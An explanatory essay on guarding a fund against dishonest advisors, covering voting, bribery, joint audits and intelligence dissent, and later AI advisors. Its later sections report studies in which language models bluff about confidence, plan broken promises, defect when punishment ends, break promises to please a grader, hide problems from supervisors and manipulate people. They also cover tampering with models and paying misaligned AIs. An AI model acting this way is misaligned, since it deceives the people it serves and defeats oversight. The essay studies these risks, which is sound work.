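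The majority rule may not be worth its cost for routine decisions. With $20 million at risk, one advisor exposes the fund to an expected loss of $2 million. Three independent advisors reduce this to $560,000, and three who half the time can only fail together reduce it to $1.28 million. If each extra opinion costs $200,000, the fund saves a net $1.04 million in the first case and $320,000 in the second. On a $2 million decision, the same two opinions would cost more than they could save.

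#### How many independent advisors does the fund really have?

Advisors can also make the same honest mistakes because they went to the same schools, read the same research or, in the case of AI models, learned from much of the same text. Statisticians measure this tendency with a correlation, r, which is 0 if the advisors' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. If n advisors are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation, then the number of effectively independent advisors is:

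n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

When r is 0.2, three advisors count as about 2.1 independent advisors, nine count as about 3.5, and no number can count as more than five. In the shared-fate example, r is 0.5, so the three advisors count as only 1.5. Finding a less similar advisor can therefore help more than adding several similar ones.

The formula measures how much averaging several numerical estimates reduces their error, so it applies only roughly to votes. The correlation between advisors' errors on routine questions may also be a poor guide to the correlation on the next large decision. Three advisors could make unrelated mistakes for years and then all take a bribe from the same company.

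### What it costs to corrupt several advisors

Dividing authority can make such bribery harder. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) models a government whose regulators may collude with the company they oversee. Splitting the regulators' tasks and their means of monitoring the company can reduce each regulator's discretion to do it favors, which makes collusion easier for the government to prevent. *Corruption and optimal regulation under common agency* (Hemsley, 2016) uses a related model and finds that separating self-interested regulators is best when the projects they oversee are large.

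Whether several advisors protect the fund better than one depends on how much it pays them. Suppose a company could gain $20 million if the fund made a bad investment, and the fund is certain to discover the betrayal afterward. A single advisor who earns $1 million a year and has $9 million in future fees to lose would want a bribe of more than $9 million. If the fund splits the same annual fee among three advisors, each has only $3 million to lose, and the company could bribe a majority for just over $6 million. Even if each advisor had a veto, so that the company had to bribe all three, it would pay no more than it would for the single advisor.

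If the fund instead pays each advisor the full fee, bribing a majority costs the company at least $18 million and bribing all three costs $27 million, more than it could gain. Hiring three advisors at that fee costs the fund an extra $2 million a year. Each additional approach also risks exposing the scheme. If each advisor has a 20% chance of reporting the offer, a company that needs all three has a 49% chance of being reported by at least one.

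Laboratory experiments give reason to doubt that adding advisors is enough on its own. In *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) had pairs of people roll dice in private. The first person rolled and reported a number, then the second did the same. They earned money only if the numbers matched, and higher numbers paid more. Honest pairs would match about 17% of the time, but the pairs reported matches about 82% of the time. In *Bringing the Four-Eyes Principle to the Lab*, Schikora (2011) found that requiring two people to make an official's decision together increased corruption.

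In both experiments, the partners could profit from the same dishonest act. An institution creates a similar situation when it gives two approvers a shared bonus based on the number of deals they complete. It would do better to pay one of them a fixed salary or a reward for catching problems.

### Dividing a decision so that nobody sees all of it

An institution can also give each advisor only part of a decision. One could estimate a company's value without knowing how much the fund plans to invest, while another checks who owns the company. This makes it harder for an advisor who plans to betray the fund to choose when to do it. In Sobel's model, the enemy can wait for a large decision only because it knows the stakes before giving advice.

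Suppose an advisor makes sixteen recommendations, and would gain $1 million by betraying the fund on any of fifteen of them and $20 million on the other. If the advisor cannot tell them apart, it can expect to gain only about $2.2 million by betraying the fund on any one of them, far less than its $9 million in future fees. In practice, an advisor may guess the stakes from the size of the company or from how urgently the fund wants an answer.

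Dividing the decision can lower or raise the risk of corruption, depending on how the parts fit together. If stealing the money requires all three advisors, the chance that they are all corrupt is 0.1%, the same as with vetoes. But if a lie about any one part is enough, the fund is exposed to three advisors instead of one, and the chance that at least one is corrupt is 27%. Dividing the decision also prevents an honest advisor from noticing a problem that is visible only when the parts are put together.

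Banks divide work this way by having one group of staff make trades and another confirm and pay for them. Barings, a British bank, let Nick Leeson run both groups in Singapore, which helped him hide the losses from his unauthorized trading. The losses reached £827 million and destroyed the bank in February 1995.

### Two people to approve a payment

Many banks require one employee to enter a large payment and another to approve it. An employee who wants to steal then needs an accomplice or someone else's password. The theft this rule prevents is hard to measure, because would-be thieves who give up leave no record. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners has repeatedly found that the typical loss is larger when several people commit a fraud than when one person does. This may be because accomplices can get around controls, though larger frauds may also need more people.

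Requiring several people to approve a decision can fail even when all of them are honest. In August 2020 Citibank meant to send about $8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent them almost $900 million of its own money. Three people had approved the payment, all believing that filling in one field in the bank's software would keep the loan's principal inside the bank. They needed to fill in three. The third approval added almost no protection because that person had made the same mistake as the other two.

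An approver can also become careless because someone else has already checked. Suppose one careful person would catch 80% of false payments. Two equally careful people working independently would catch 96%. But if each relies on the other and catches only 50%, together they catch 75%, fewer than one careful person would catch alone. Banks can reduce this problem by making the second person rebuild the payment from the original documents instead of reviewing a completed form. They can also insert false payments to test whether approvers are paying attention.

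### Two firms to audit one company

Joint audits offer much better evidence on whether two checkers are better than one. In a joint audit, two accounting firms plan the audit together, divide the work, review each other's part and sign a single report for which both are liable. France began requiring joint audits for listed companies in 1966, after serious failures in auditing and corporate governance, according to *Joint Audit in France* (2022) by H3C, the country's audit regulator at the time. Egypt, India and Saudi Arabia are among the countries that require them in particular industries, according to *Joint Audit* by IFAC, the international accounting profession's main federation.

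Denmark also required two auditors for decades, but its law did not specify how they should share the work. *Joint Audit*, a research review by Ratzinger-Sakel, Audousset-Coulier and colleagues (2013), reports that one firm often billed more than 80% of the fees. Danes called the least active partners "lunch auditors". According to H3C's *Mandatory joint audits in France and Denmark*, they attended a few meetings, read the plan and a summary, and signed the report. Such extreme cases were apparently not widespread, but the name damaged the whole system's reputation.

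After a major scandal at a listed company, the Danish parliament voted in 2001 to abolish the requirement for a second auditor, and the change took effect in 2005. The share of listed companies using a single auditor rose from 68% that year to 98% in 2019. The companies' choice is weak evidence about a second auditor's value to investors, because the companies paid the fees and could have had their own reasons for wanting less scrutiny.

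France had similar problems but kept the system and tightened its rules. A 1993 report found that at about 20 of the 100 largest French companies, both auditors belonged to the same network. France banned the practice that year, and many of these companies then replaced one of their auditors. Since 2007, a professional standard has required auditors to divide the work evenly and review each other's part. Each must also understand the company well enough to form an opinion on its accounts as a whole. This makes it harder for either to claim that a problem was in the other's half.

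H3C says that auditors now conduct the vast majority of joint audits in a balanced way. However, H3C supervised the system it was assessing, and France's financial markets regulator found some significantly unequal fee splits in 2011.

#### Did the second auditor improve the accounts?

In Denmark, a second auditor seems to have raised costs without a clear benefit. Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen (2017), in *Consequences of the Abandonment of Mandatory Joint Audit*, studied listed non-financial companies from 2002 to 2010 and found that joint audits had higher fees but no significant link to abnormal accruals. Holm and Thinggaard (2014), in *Leaving a joint audit system*, found that dropping the second auditor saved companies money only in the short term, and only if one of the two auditors had dominated the audit.

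The most recent French evidence is more favorable. *Mandated joint audits* (Biswas, Lont and colleagues, 2026) used a large sample of European companies to assess a British proposal for joint audits. It found that French companies paid higher fees, but their audits carried less risk. It also examined how readily auditors warned that a company might not survive, and concluded that joint audits improved quality.

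The Danish result may apply more to lunch auditors than to two firms that share the work properly. The French result could reflect other differences between countries, such as French auditors' fixed six-year terms. An earlier comparison of French and German companies, which Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues review, found higher fees in France but no improvement in quality. Swedish companies that chose joint audits had more cautious accounts and better credit ratings, but this may be because well-run companies are more willing to pay for a second auditor.

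These studies, like those of rotation, do not directly measure deliberate betrayal. Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues also describe a theoretical model in which two auditors are worse than one. Each may rely on the other's work, and the company can play them off against each other by favoring whichever is more agreeable.

Joint audits can also make rotation less disruptive. In South Africa, a company with two auditors must rotate them but may not let both leave in the same year. The auditor who stays already knows the company, and the new one can question earlier decisions. The fund could do the same by giving two advisors overlapping terms.

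### Organizing an argument

Some decisions are too uncertain for anyone to check advice against documents. In 1972 the political scientist Alexander George proposed "multiple advocacy" for such decisions in US foreign policy. Officials who disagree argue their cases before the president, while a neutral manager makes sure each view gets a fair hearing. George thought this would work only if the advocates had similar access to information, analytical help and influence, the president took part, and there was enough time.

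George's conditions address a weakness of simply inviting several advisors to a meeting. The most powerful department may have the most staff and secret information, so the others cannot challenge its claims even if they suspect it is wrong. The neutral manager can give the weaker side an analyst or more time. But a manager who favors one policy can use the same authority to weaken its opponents.

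The main evidence comes from historical cases. Burke and Greenstein's *How Presidents Test Reality* (1989) compares Eisenhower's decision not to intervene in Indochina in 1954 with Johnson's decision to escalate the war in Vietnam in 1965. Eisenhower's advisors debated the options more systematically. Johnson heard strong objections from George Ball, a senior State Department official, but went ahead. The comparison suggests that systematic debate may help, but the two presidents faced different circumstances, and one pair of decisions is not enough to isolate the effect of the debates.

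#### Team B

In 1976 the CIA tested a different kind of debate, in which panels of outsiders examined the same secret evidence as its own analysts and wrote competing assessments. The CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, agreed to this after members of a presidential advisory board argued that the agency was underestimating the Soviet Union. The most controversial panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet strategic aims. It became known as Team B, and the CIA's analysts as Team A.

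The organizers chose Pipes panel members who already took a darker view of Soviet aims than the CIA did. An opposing bias can be useful in Krishna and Morgan's model, but this debate was uneven because the CIA sent fairly junior analysts to face prominent scholars and former officials. In 1978 the Senate Intelligence Committee criticized the panel for representing only one segment of opinion.

Later evidence contradicted many of Team B's claims. It predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice the actual number. When it found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines, it suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one without the Americans noticing. The CIA later concluded that from 1974 to 1986 it had consistently overestimated how fast the Soviet Union would modernize its nuclear forces. If Team A's forecasts were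 too high, a decision-maker who averaged them with Team B's higher ones would have been further from the truth than if he or she had heard only Team A.

#### A permanent devil's advocate

Israel tried to make disagreement part of its intelligence service after Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack in October 1973. Military intelligence, which dominated the country's assessments, had judged war unlikely. It believed Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel, and it mistook signs of an attack for exercises. The commission that investigated the failure wanted other agencies to produce their own assessments, so that the government would no longer depend on a single agency.

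Military intelligence also set up a small office to argue against its own conclusions. Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of its research division, described the office in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007). Experienced officers staff it and can send their papers directly to the head of military intelligence and other senior decision-makers. This makes it harder for a supervisor to bury an objection.

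If a devil's advocate objects to every assessment, readers cannot tell from an objection alone whether the assessment is wrong. They have to judge the evidence it presents, which takes time, and they may stop trying after several false alarms. Israeli military intelligence had a devil's advocate office but was still surprised by Hamas's attack in October 2023. This does not prove that the office is useless, because successful warnings are hard to count and often remain secret.

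Advisors who really disagree may work better than advisors assigned to disagree. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, found that people came up with more and better ideas after hearing someone who really disagreed than after hearing someone who had been told to disagree. An institution can encourage real disagreement by hiring people who already disagree and protecting their jobs, though Team B shows the danger of choosing them all from one side.

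### When the decision-maker chooses the answer it likes

Consulting several advisors can make it easier for decision-makers to fool themselves. Suppose the fund's chief executive wants to buy a company, and each of three independent advisors has a 10% chance of wrongly supporting the purchase. If the chief executive follows the majority, the chance of a wrong approval is 2.8%. If one favorable report is enough to justify the purchase, the chance rises to 27%, almost three times the risk with a single advisor. An advisor who wants to be hired again also has an incentive to write the kind of report the chief executive prefers.

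The fund should therefore decide how to combine the answers before asking for them, and its board should receive every report the fund commissioned. The fund should also set a deadline and decide what happens if someone misses it. If each of three advisors has a 90% chance of finishing by Friday, there is only a 73% chance that all three will. Without a rule for a missing report, the chief executive can go ahead with whichever two have arrived.

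## Do AI advisors trade on their reputation as the theory says?

All four defenses assume an advisor that wants something lasting, expects a future, keeps one identity and can be caught. Human advisors usually fit this description, since they want an income and a good name, expect to work for years, and keep the same name and license from client to client. In the honesty condition, V is zero for an advisor that wants nothing lasting or expects no future. An advisor that can change its identity loses little when a client exposes it. If nobody can catch the advisor, p is zero and no bond is large enough to keep it honest.

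An AI model may have none of these traits. Its provider can run thousands of copies at once, replace it with a new version under the same name, and change its instructions without telling the fund. Researchers have begun to test how models behave when their reputation is at stake, mostly in games of ten rounds or fewer.

### A game about confidence

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who has one task in each of two rounds. She can do the task herself, which always works, or delegate it to an AI agent, which may fail. In the paper's experiments, a finished task is worth 1.00 to her, the effort of doing it herself reduces that by 0.50, and the agent charges 0.10 whether or not it succeeds. The agent has an 85% chance of success on an easy task and 15% on a hard one. Only the agent has access to the task's difficulty, and it reports its confidence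 as either 85% or 15%.

Delegating an easy task leaves the user with 0.75 on average, compared with 0.50 for doing it herself, but delegating a hard one leaves her with 0.05, so she wants to delegate only the easy ones. An honest agent always reports the truth, while a strategic agent reports whatever earns it the most in fees. The user doesn't know which type of agent she has or how often it draws easy tasks. She revises her opinion as she goes, but sees whether the agent succeeded only if she delegates.

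Honest reporting is never an equilibrium in this game. If the user believed that even strategic agents told the truth, she would attribute every failure after a confident report to bad luck, since 15% of easy tasks fail anyway. A strategic agent with a hard task could then claim 85% confidence, collect the fee, and fail without looking less honest, because the lie would pass for an honest mistake, as in Benabou and Laroque's model. The agent would therefore lie, and the user's belief would be wrong.

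A strategic agent bluffs on every hard task if the user would trust it even after a failure. If one failure would end her trust, the honesty condition applies. A bluff earns one fee now but has an 85% chance of failing, which would cost the agent the next fee. The agent still bluffs every time if it values this round's fee at more than 0.85 times the next one. A more patient agent bluffs on only some hard tasks, but never stops entirely, because a user who expected no bluffs would forgive every failure.

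### How a language model played it

Arghal and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, play the agent. They told it that it was strategic, asked it to maximize its fees, and gave it the true chance of success on each task, so it could not misreport by accident. They created 100 situations by varying the user's opinion of the agent and the relative weight of the two rounds, and collected about 4,000 reports.

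The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail, but it reported truthfully on 98% of easy tasks.

In many of these situations, the theory predicts even more bluffing than the agent did. When the first round carried the most weight and the user was willing to trust the agent, the theory predicts that it would bluff on every hard task, but it bluffed on only 72%. When the agent's reputation could survive a failure, the theory predicts that it would bluff every time regardless of the weights, but its rate ranged from 55% to 75%.

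This restraint seems to come from misjudging the user, not from honesty. The model was asked to state what it expected to earn from each report. In situations where the user was certain to delegate after a confident report, it put the chance at 68% on average. When its reputation was safe, it expected only 44% of the next fee, although it was certain to receive the full amount. When its own estimates favored one report, it chose that report 95% of the time. A model that understood users better would probably bluff more, so an institution shouldn't count on the restraint lasting.

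That diagnosis depends partly on how the researchers questioned the model. When they had it predict the user's decisions directly, most of the income it missed came from not acting on its own predictions.

The model's average bluffing rate sometimes matched the theory's prediction, even though the model seemed to respond little to what the user believed. When the agent was patient and one failure would end the user's trust, the theory predicts bluffing on 57% of hard tasks on average, and the model bluffed on 53% to 59%. But the predicted rate ranges from 14% to 93% depending on the user's beliefs, while the model's rate stayed between about 52% and 62%.

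The researchers calculated that a user who took the model's reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could gain by delegating to an honest agent. Even if she knew exactly how often the model bluffed, 71% of that loss would remain. To see why, suppose that half of all tasks are easy and every agent is strategic. The user gains 0.25 on each easy task she delegates and loses 0.45 on each hard one. If the agent bluffs on 56% of hard tasks, her losses cancel her gains, and refusing to delegate would also gain her nothing.

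The researchers also gave the model math questions without telling it its chance of success. Outside the game, its average confidence was 82% and it got 73% right. Inside the game, its confidence rose to 86% and its accuracy fell to 67%. Of the answers it gave with at least 90% confidence, 87% were right outside the game and 74% inside it.

These results show what one model does when people give it a selfish goal, not that it would choose such a goal itself.

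### Lies that agents plan in advance

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to maximize their own payoffs but did not assign them a dishonest role. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in six games, each played by groups of five agents over ten rounds. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced publicly what it would do, and then acted. The private plans showed whether an agent that broke its word had planned to. The full study covers about 126,000 turns by individual agents.

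When all five agents used the same model, the share of announcements they broke ranged from zero to 98.6%. This share depended on the game at least as much as on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 broke no announcements in a game where everyone's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort, but broke 62% in one where somebody has to volunteer to give up some reward. In the conditions with the most broken announcements, agents had planned more than 90% of the breaches, except for GPT-5.2 in the volunteering game, which had planned only 4.5%.

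In one game, five diners split a bill equally. Each does better by ordering the expensive dish, but all would be better off if everyone ordered the cheap one. GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one at least 90% of the time in every round. Claude Opus 4.6 agents did so every time in the first round, but broke 6% of their announcements in the second and between 12% and 28% after that. They became more honest but no more cooperative, because they kept ordering the expensive dish but usually announced it beforehand.

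In most of the 18 combinations of model and game, lying started high and then fell or stayed level, which is nearly the reverse of reputation milking. The rate of lying never rose by more than four percentage points in the final round. However, the prompts did not include the number of rounds, so the agents could not time a betrayal for the end. Every round also had the same stakes, so there was no higher-stakes round to wait for.

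Some broken promises hurt no one. Llama agents in the dining game usually announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, which left all of them better off than the GPT-5.2 agents. But when one Llama agent joined four Claude agents, it earned an average of 0.02 a round, compared with 2.62 for each of the others. The Llama agent seemed to treat announcements as commitments, and the Claude agents exploited this from the first round on. Shi and colleagues also caution that the private plans are generated text and may not reflect how the models reached their decisions.

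### Does a model expect a future?

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports the closest laboratory pattern to reputation milking. The study tested 25 models and told them how many rounds they would play. In ten-round games that rewarded cooperation, Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than 54% of the time through the ninth. It never cooperated in the tenth, when nobody could punish it. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with typically 10% to 20% for people. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated at all. The most advanced models played each combination of game and opponent only once, so their exact percentages are uncertain.

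Gemini's behavior is a textbook last-period effect, but it doesn't prove that the model planned a betrayal from the start. A player that considered each round separately would have behaved the same way if it noticed in the tenth round that retaliation was no longer possible.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar difference between companies' models. A Gemini model became less forgiving as the chance of the game ending after each round rose, and at 75% it always defected. An OpenAI model became more forgiving as that chance rose from 10% to 25%. *SODE* (2026) found that reasoning models often calculated the payoff from a single turn and defected, which left them worse off. An advisor that reasons this way has a V close to zero, however much future business the fund offers.

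The threat of losing future work may therefore restrain one model and have no effect on another, and it may stop working after an update. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50% with GPT-4o Mini to 6% with GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% with Gemini 3 Flash. An older AI model's record may be a poor guide to the version that replaces it, whereas a human advisor with a ten-year record is the same person who earned it.

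### What training makes a model pursue

V also depends on the model's goals. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training teaches models to seek high scores from whatever grades their work. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's attempts at tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. A model that aims for a high score behaves just like one that aims to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what they intend.

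To tell the two apart, the researchers took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from one training run, neither with safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents. Some copies learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete a coding task.

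The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A test in which models could falsify reports gave a similar result. The late version also sided with the grader more often on harmless coding style choices, such as which quotation marks to use.

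These results come from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and the invented documents may have changed the models in other ways. Safety training might reduce the tendency, but Højmark and colleagues warn that it might just teach a model what graders look for when they test honesty.

If an advisor wants a high score for its own sake, it does not care about losing next year's fee, and it stays honest only while it believes that a grader rewards honesty. If it wants good scores in order to protect some other aim, such as avoiding retraining, it is much closer to Sobel's enemy. Neither the experiment nor a good track record can distinguish these motives.

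Reading a model's written reasoning would catch only some of this behavior. In tests designed to reveal it, the two o3 versions mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but acted to please a grader in 39% to 42%. Some models also recognized that they were being tested and chose the answer they thought the testers wanted. But institutions can put the same question to fresh copies of an AI advisor hundreds of times, changing the stakes each time, which they can't do with a human advisor. This raises p if the model cannot tell the tests from the real decision.

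### Has a model ever built trust in order to betray it?

None of these studies shows an AI model building trust over a long period for a betrayal it planned itself. Two other studies used longer interactions, but they don't show this either.

*LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave 11 models a series of 14 linked consulting tasks, from market research to a launch plan. A simulated supervisor reviewed the work and adjusted its trust in the model. Random setbacks, such as the loss of survey data, put pressure on the models to invent results. The models deceived the supervisor more under greater pressure, and its trust fell. Some followed one deception with another. The models mostly hid problems as they arose, rather than building trust to exploit later.

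The longest experiment is *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025), in which 22 people exchanged messages with two partners for a week. The participants believed both partners were human, but one was a language model. They trusted the model more than the human and complied with its requests 46% of the time, compared with 18% for the human. A model can evidently build trust over a week and use it to get people to do things, but the researchers gave this model that goal.

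Models can weigh a fee against their reputation, plan a lie and stop cooperating when punishment is no longer possible. Short games can reveal these abilities, which reputation milking requires, but not whether a model would pursue an aim of its own for years. In these games, the prompt supplies the goal, and ten rounds of history fit easily into one conversation. The fund's advisor would have to pursue its plan across thousands of conversations, perhaps without remembering any of them.

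But a model might not need patience or memory to exploit its reputation. If it had learned to give good advice except when the stakes were very high, it would build the same record as an advisor that was waiting for a chance to exploit trust. The ten-round games above gave every round equal stakes, but a short game could test for this by making one round worth far more than the rest, as Ettinger and Jehiel did with human subjects.

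### Whose betrayal is it?

Bad advice from an AI model can serve the model's own aims, the provider's interests, or those of someone who has tampered with the model. The fund may be unable to tell from the advice which of these it serves, but the four assumptions hold to different degrees in each case.

| Assumption | Human advisor | AI model | Provider | Tamperer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants something lasting | Usually income and a good name | Unclear; perhaps a high score or the goal in its prompt | Yes, revenue | Perhaps only a single gain |
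| Expects a future | Yes, until a known end | Varies by model | Yes, unless it is failing | Not as the fund's advisor |
| Keeps one identity | Yes | Not reliably, since versions change | Usually, as a legal entity | Hides behind the model |
| Can be caught | Sometimes | Lies can look like errors, but copies allow repeated tests | Yes, if customers compare results | Yes, but suspicion may fall on the model first |

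The theory fits the provider better than it fits the model. A provider can lose customers and face lawsuits, so it has a large V. But it may also have a large G, because it can give biased advice to many customers at once. If it could gain $100,000 from each of 1,000 funds, it would make $100 million without any one fund losing enough to justify an investigation.

A provider could get its model to bluff more often without ordering it to lie. In experiments by Arghal and colleagues, the bluffing rate ranged from 56% to 86% depending on how the request was worded, and a trusting user lost between 68% and 85% of her potential gain. The researchers point out that a provider could exploit this through the system prompt, the standing instructions that users never see. A provider that charges for each task, whether or not the model succeeds, has the same incentive as the agent in the game.

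A hacker or one of the provider's own employees could tamper with a model. Højmark and colleagues showed that a fairly small amount of extra training can change whom a model serves. To check their method, they trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. They also rewrote the training examples so that each version would treat pleasing its target as its own goal. The training worked unevenly, and in three of four tests the version meant to serve users still leaned slightly toward the grader.

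Someone who tampers with the advisor risks their own future income, not the advisor's. Suppose an engineer at the provider earns $400,000 a year and has a 50% chance of being caught and dismissed. At a discount factor of 0.9, the engineer's future pay is worth $3.6 million, so the risk of dismissal outweighs a bribe of up to $1.8 million. The threat of prison would raise that figure, but the $9 million in future fees from the fund would not, because the provider would lose that money.

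## Can an AI advisor be bonded?

An AI model has no money of its own, so someone else, most obviously its provider, has to post its bond. In the running example, the provider would deposit $11 million and forfeit it if the fund proved the model's advice was dishonest.

The bond deters the provider from slanting the advice, as it would deter a human advisor. But a model with aims of its own loses nothing when the fund keeps the provider's deposit, so the bond deters it only if it cares about the provider's money or about what the provider would do after losing it. A hacker who has tampered with the model loses nothing either. Against the model and the hacker, the bond can otherwise work only by giving the provider a reason to test and guard the model.

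### What a provider would do to protect its deposit

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model will give dishonest advice on the $20 million decision, and the provider could cut this to 1% by spending $600,000 on tests and corrections. If the fund is certain to discover a betrayal and leave, the tests save the provider 4% of its $9 million in future fees, or $360,000, so it doesn't run them. If the provider would also lose an $11 million bond, the tests save it 4% of $20 million, or $800,000, so it runs them. If the fund would catch only half of all betrayals, the bond would have to be $21 million for the tests to cover their cost.

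A provider with many clients can spread the cost of testing, but it may have to pay out on all its bonds at once. If 1,000 funds use copies of the same model and each requires an $11 million bond, one shared flaw could cost the provider $11 billion. An insurer that took over this risk would have the same problem, whereas a car insurer can count on most of its customers not crashing on the same day.

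A bond also gives the provider a reason to keep quiet about any flaw it finds, because telling the fund would help the fund claim the money. The contract could reduce this problem by letting a provider keep part of its deposit if it reports the flaw first.

### Giving the model something of its own to lose

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose letting advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue. They want to prevent violent conflict between people and future AI systems that can do most work better than people can. Under current law, an AI system is its owner's property, and the owner has good reason to shut down or retrain a system whose goals differ from its own. A system that already expects to be shut down has little to fear from a further penalty.

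Salib and Goldstein argue that a promise not to shut the system down would not solve this, because people could not credibly commit to keeping it as AI systems became more capable. Such a promise would also help the AI system only at people's expense. Ordinary trade can benefit both sides. For example, people might offer computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. Courts can enforce deals of that size, and either side would risk losing many future deals if it attacked the other.

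An AI advisor that owned money could post its own bond. This would work only if the advisor wanted something money could buy, and a model that only wants high scores from its grader may not. A model with money could also use it to do harm, such as by paying people to help it escape its owner's control. Salib and Goldstein themselves say these rights would leave open many routes to catastrophic conflict.

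*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. Under its design, the people affected by an AI agent contribute money for or against letting it continue, and the result determines how much computing power it gets. The company that deploys the agent posts a liability bond. The agent owns nothing, so it cannot pay for its own permission to run. Its chips work only with a signed license, so a loss of public support would affect the agent directly, though this deters it only if it wants to keep running. Chandra and colleagues say the main unsolved problem is that the agent might manipulate the people who decide.

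### Paying a model to cooperate

A promised reward can work like a bond, because a model that misbehaves loses it. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, proposes rewarding AI systems that have harmful goals but are too weak to seize power. In return, these systems would help people guard against more dangerous ones built later.

A reward deters less if the model doubts that it will get paid. If the fund promises $11 million and the model sees one chance in four of receiving it, the promise deters no better than a guaranteed $2.75 million. The fund would have to promise $44 million to make up for the doubt. The model would have good reason for doubt. As Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out, people control much of what an AI system sees and remembers, so an offer might be another test. A trust could hold the money, and a court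 could force its trustees to pay, but the model would still have to learn about the trust from people who might be deceiving it.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* describes several other obstacles. The people making the offer may have no authority to grant what the AI system wants. For example, the fund cannot promise that the provider will not retrain the model. Someone else may offer the model more, or it may want something so easy to provide that withholding it would be wrong. According to the taxonomy, a deal can still work with an AI system whose goals are inconsistent, as long as the system behaves better when offered one and responds to whether the people offering it seem likely to keep their word. The fund could test whether an offer improves behavior by making it to some copies of the model and not to others.

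The main obstacle for advice is that people often cannot check whether the AI system is keeping its side of the deal. The taxonomy therefore describes deals as most promising when people can verify at once what the system provides, such as evidence that a system has harmful goals. A promise of ten years of honest advice is much harder to verify. When a model is about to be retired, the fund might do better to offer it a reward for identifying recommendations it had slanted, since the fund could check each confession against the original documents.

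### When an agent can change its name

Some AI agents now offer services under their own identities and receive payments directly. ERC-8004, a standard proposed in August 2025, lets an agent register an identity and collect ratings from clients on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. The standard doesn't tie that identity to a real person or company, so whoever controls the agent can steal from a client, abandon the identity and register a new one.

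*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent in this position. The agent's reputation depends on its average rating and the length of the record behind it, and both bring in business. In each period, the agent can work honestly for a fee, or steal part of the money it handles and start again with a worse reputation. As with a human advisor, a better reputation raises both the agent's future income and the amount it can steal.

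Which effect is stronger depends partly on the fee. Suppose the agent charges 2%, could steal half of what it handles, and has a discount factor of 0.9. If reputations change very slowly, another dollar of business in every period is worth 20 cents in present and future fees. Stealing half of that dollar once is worth 50 cents, so each improvement in the agent's reputation makes theft more tempting. With a fee above 5%, a better reputation would make theft less tempting.

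An advisor that can easily get a new identity loses less by stealing, because it loses income only until it has rebuilt its business. If the fund's advisor could return under another name and find a similar client after two years, it would lose $1.71 million in fees instead of $9 million. The bond needed to deter a $20 million betrayal would then rise from $11 million to about $18.3 million.

A dishonest agent can do even better by keeping its old name than by taking a new one, since one terrible rating may do little damage to a long record. Gatta and colleagues found that forcing a caught agent to start from scratch generally deters theft better than letting it continue with a damaged reputation. A marketplace therefore needs to strip an agent of its accumulated reputation after a proven theft, as well as make new identities expensive.

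#### How large the deposit must be

Clients can make up for a weak reputation penalty by requiring a deposit in proportion to the money the agent handles. The short-run threshold in *Tempting the Agent* compares what the agent gets from stealing now with what it gets from working honestly now. With every amount expressed as a share of the most the agent could handle, the deposit must be at least:

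(share that can be stolen − fee − cost of restarting) ÷ (1 − cost of locking up each dollar)

Suppose the agent can steal half of the money, charges 2%, pays 1% to lock up its deposit and can restart for free. The threshold is 0.48 ÷ 0.99, or about 48.5%. To handle $10 million and earn a $200,000 fee, the agent would have to deposit $4.85 million. If restarting cost it 10% of the money handled, the threshold would fall to about 38.4%.

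The threshold ignores future income, so it best fits an agent that can return at once under a new name with all its old business. At a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that could never rebuild its business would need a deposit of only a third. The threshold also ignores the cost of doing the work well, and that cost makes theft somewhat more attractive.

The calculation assumes that a thief always loses its deposit. If clients could prove only half of all thefts, the deposit would have to be about 98% of the money handled. Dishonest advice is harder to prove than theft, so an advisor would need to post even more.

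#### When a larger deposit backfires

Gatta and colleagues show that raising the required deposit never leads an honest agent to put more effort into its work and may lead it to put in less. Good work attracts more clients, but the agent has to lock up more money to serve them, so a larger deposit makes each new client worth less to the agent. Larger deposits may therefore make clients safer from theft but worsen the service they get.

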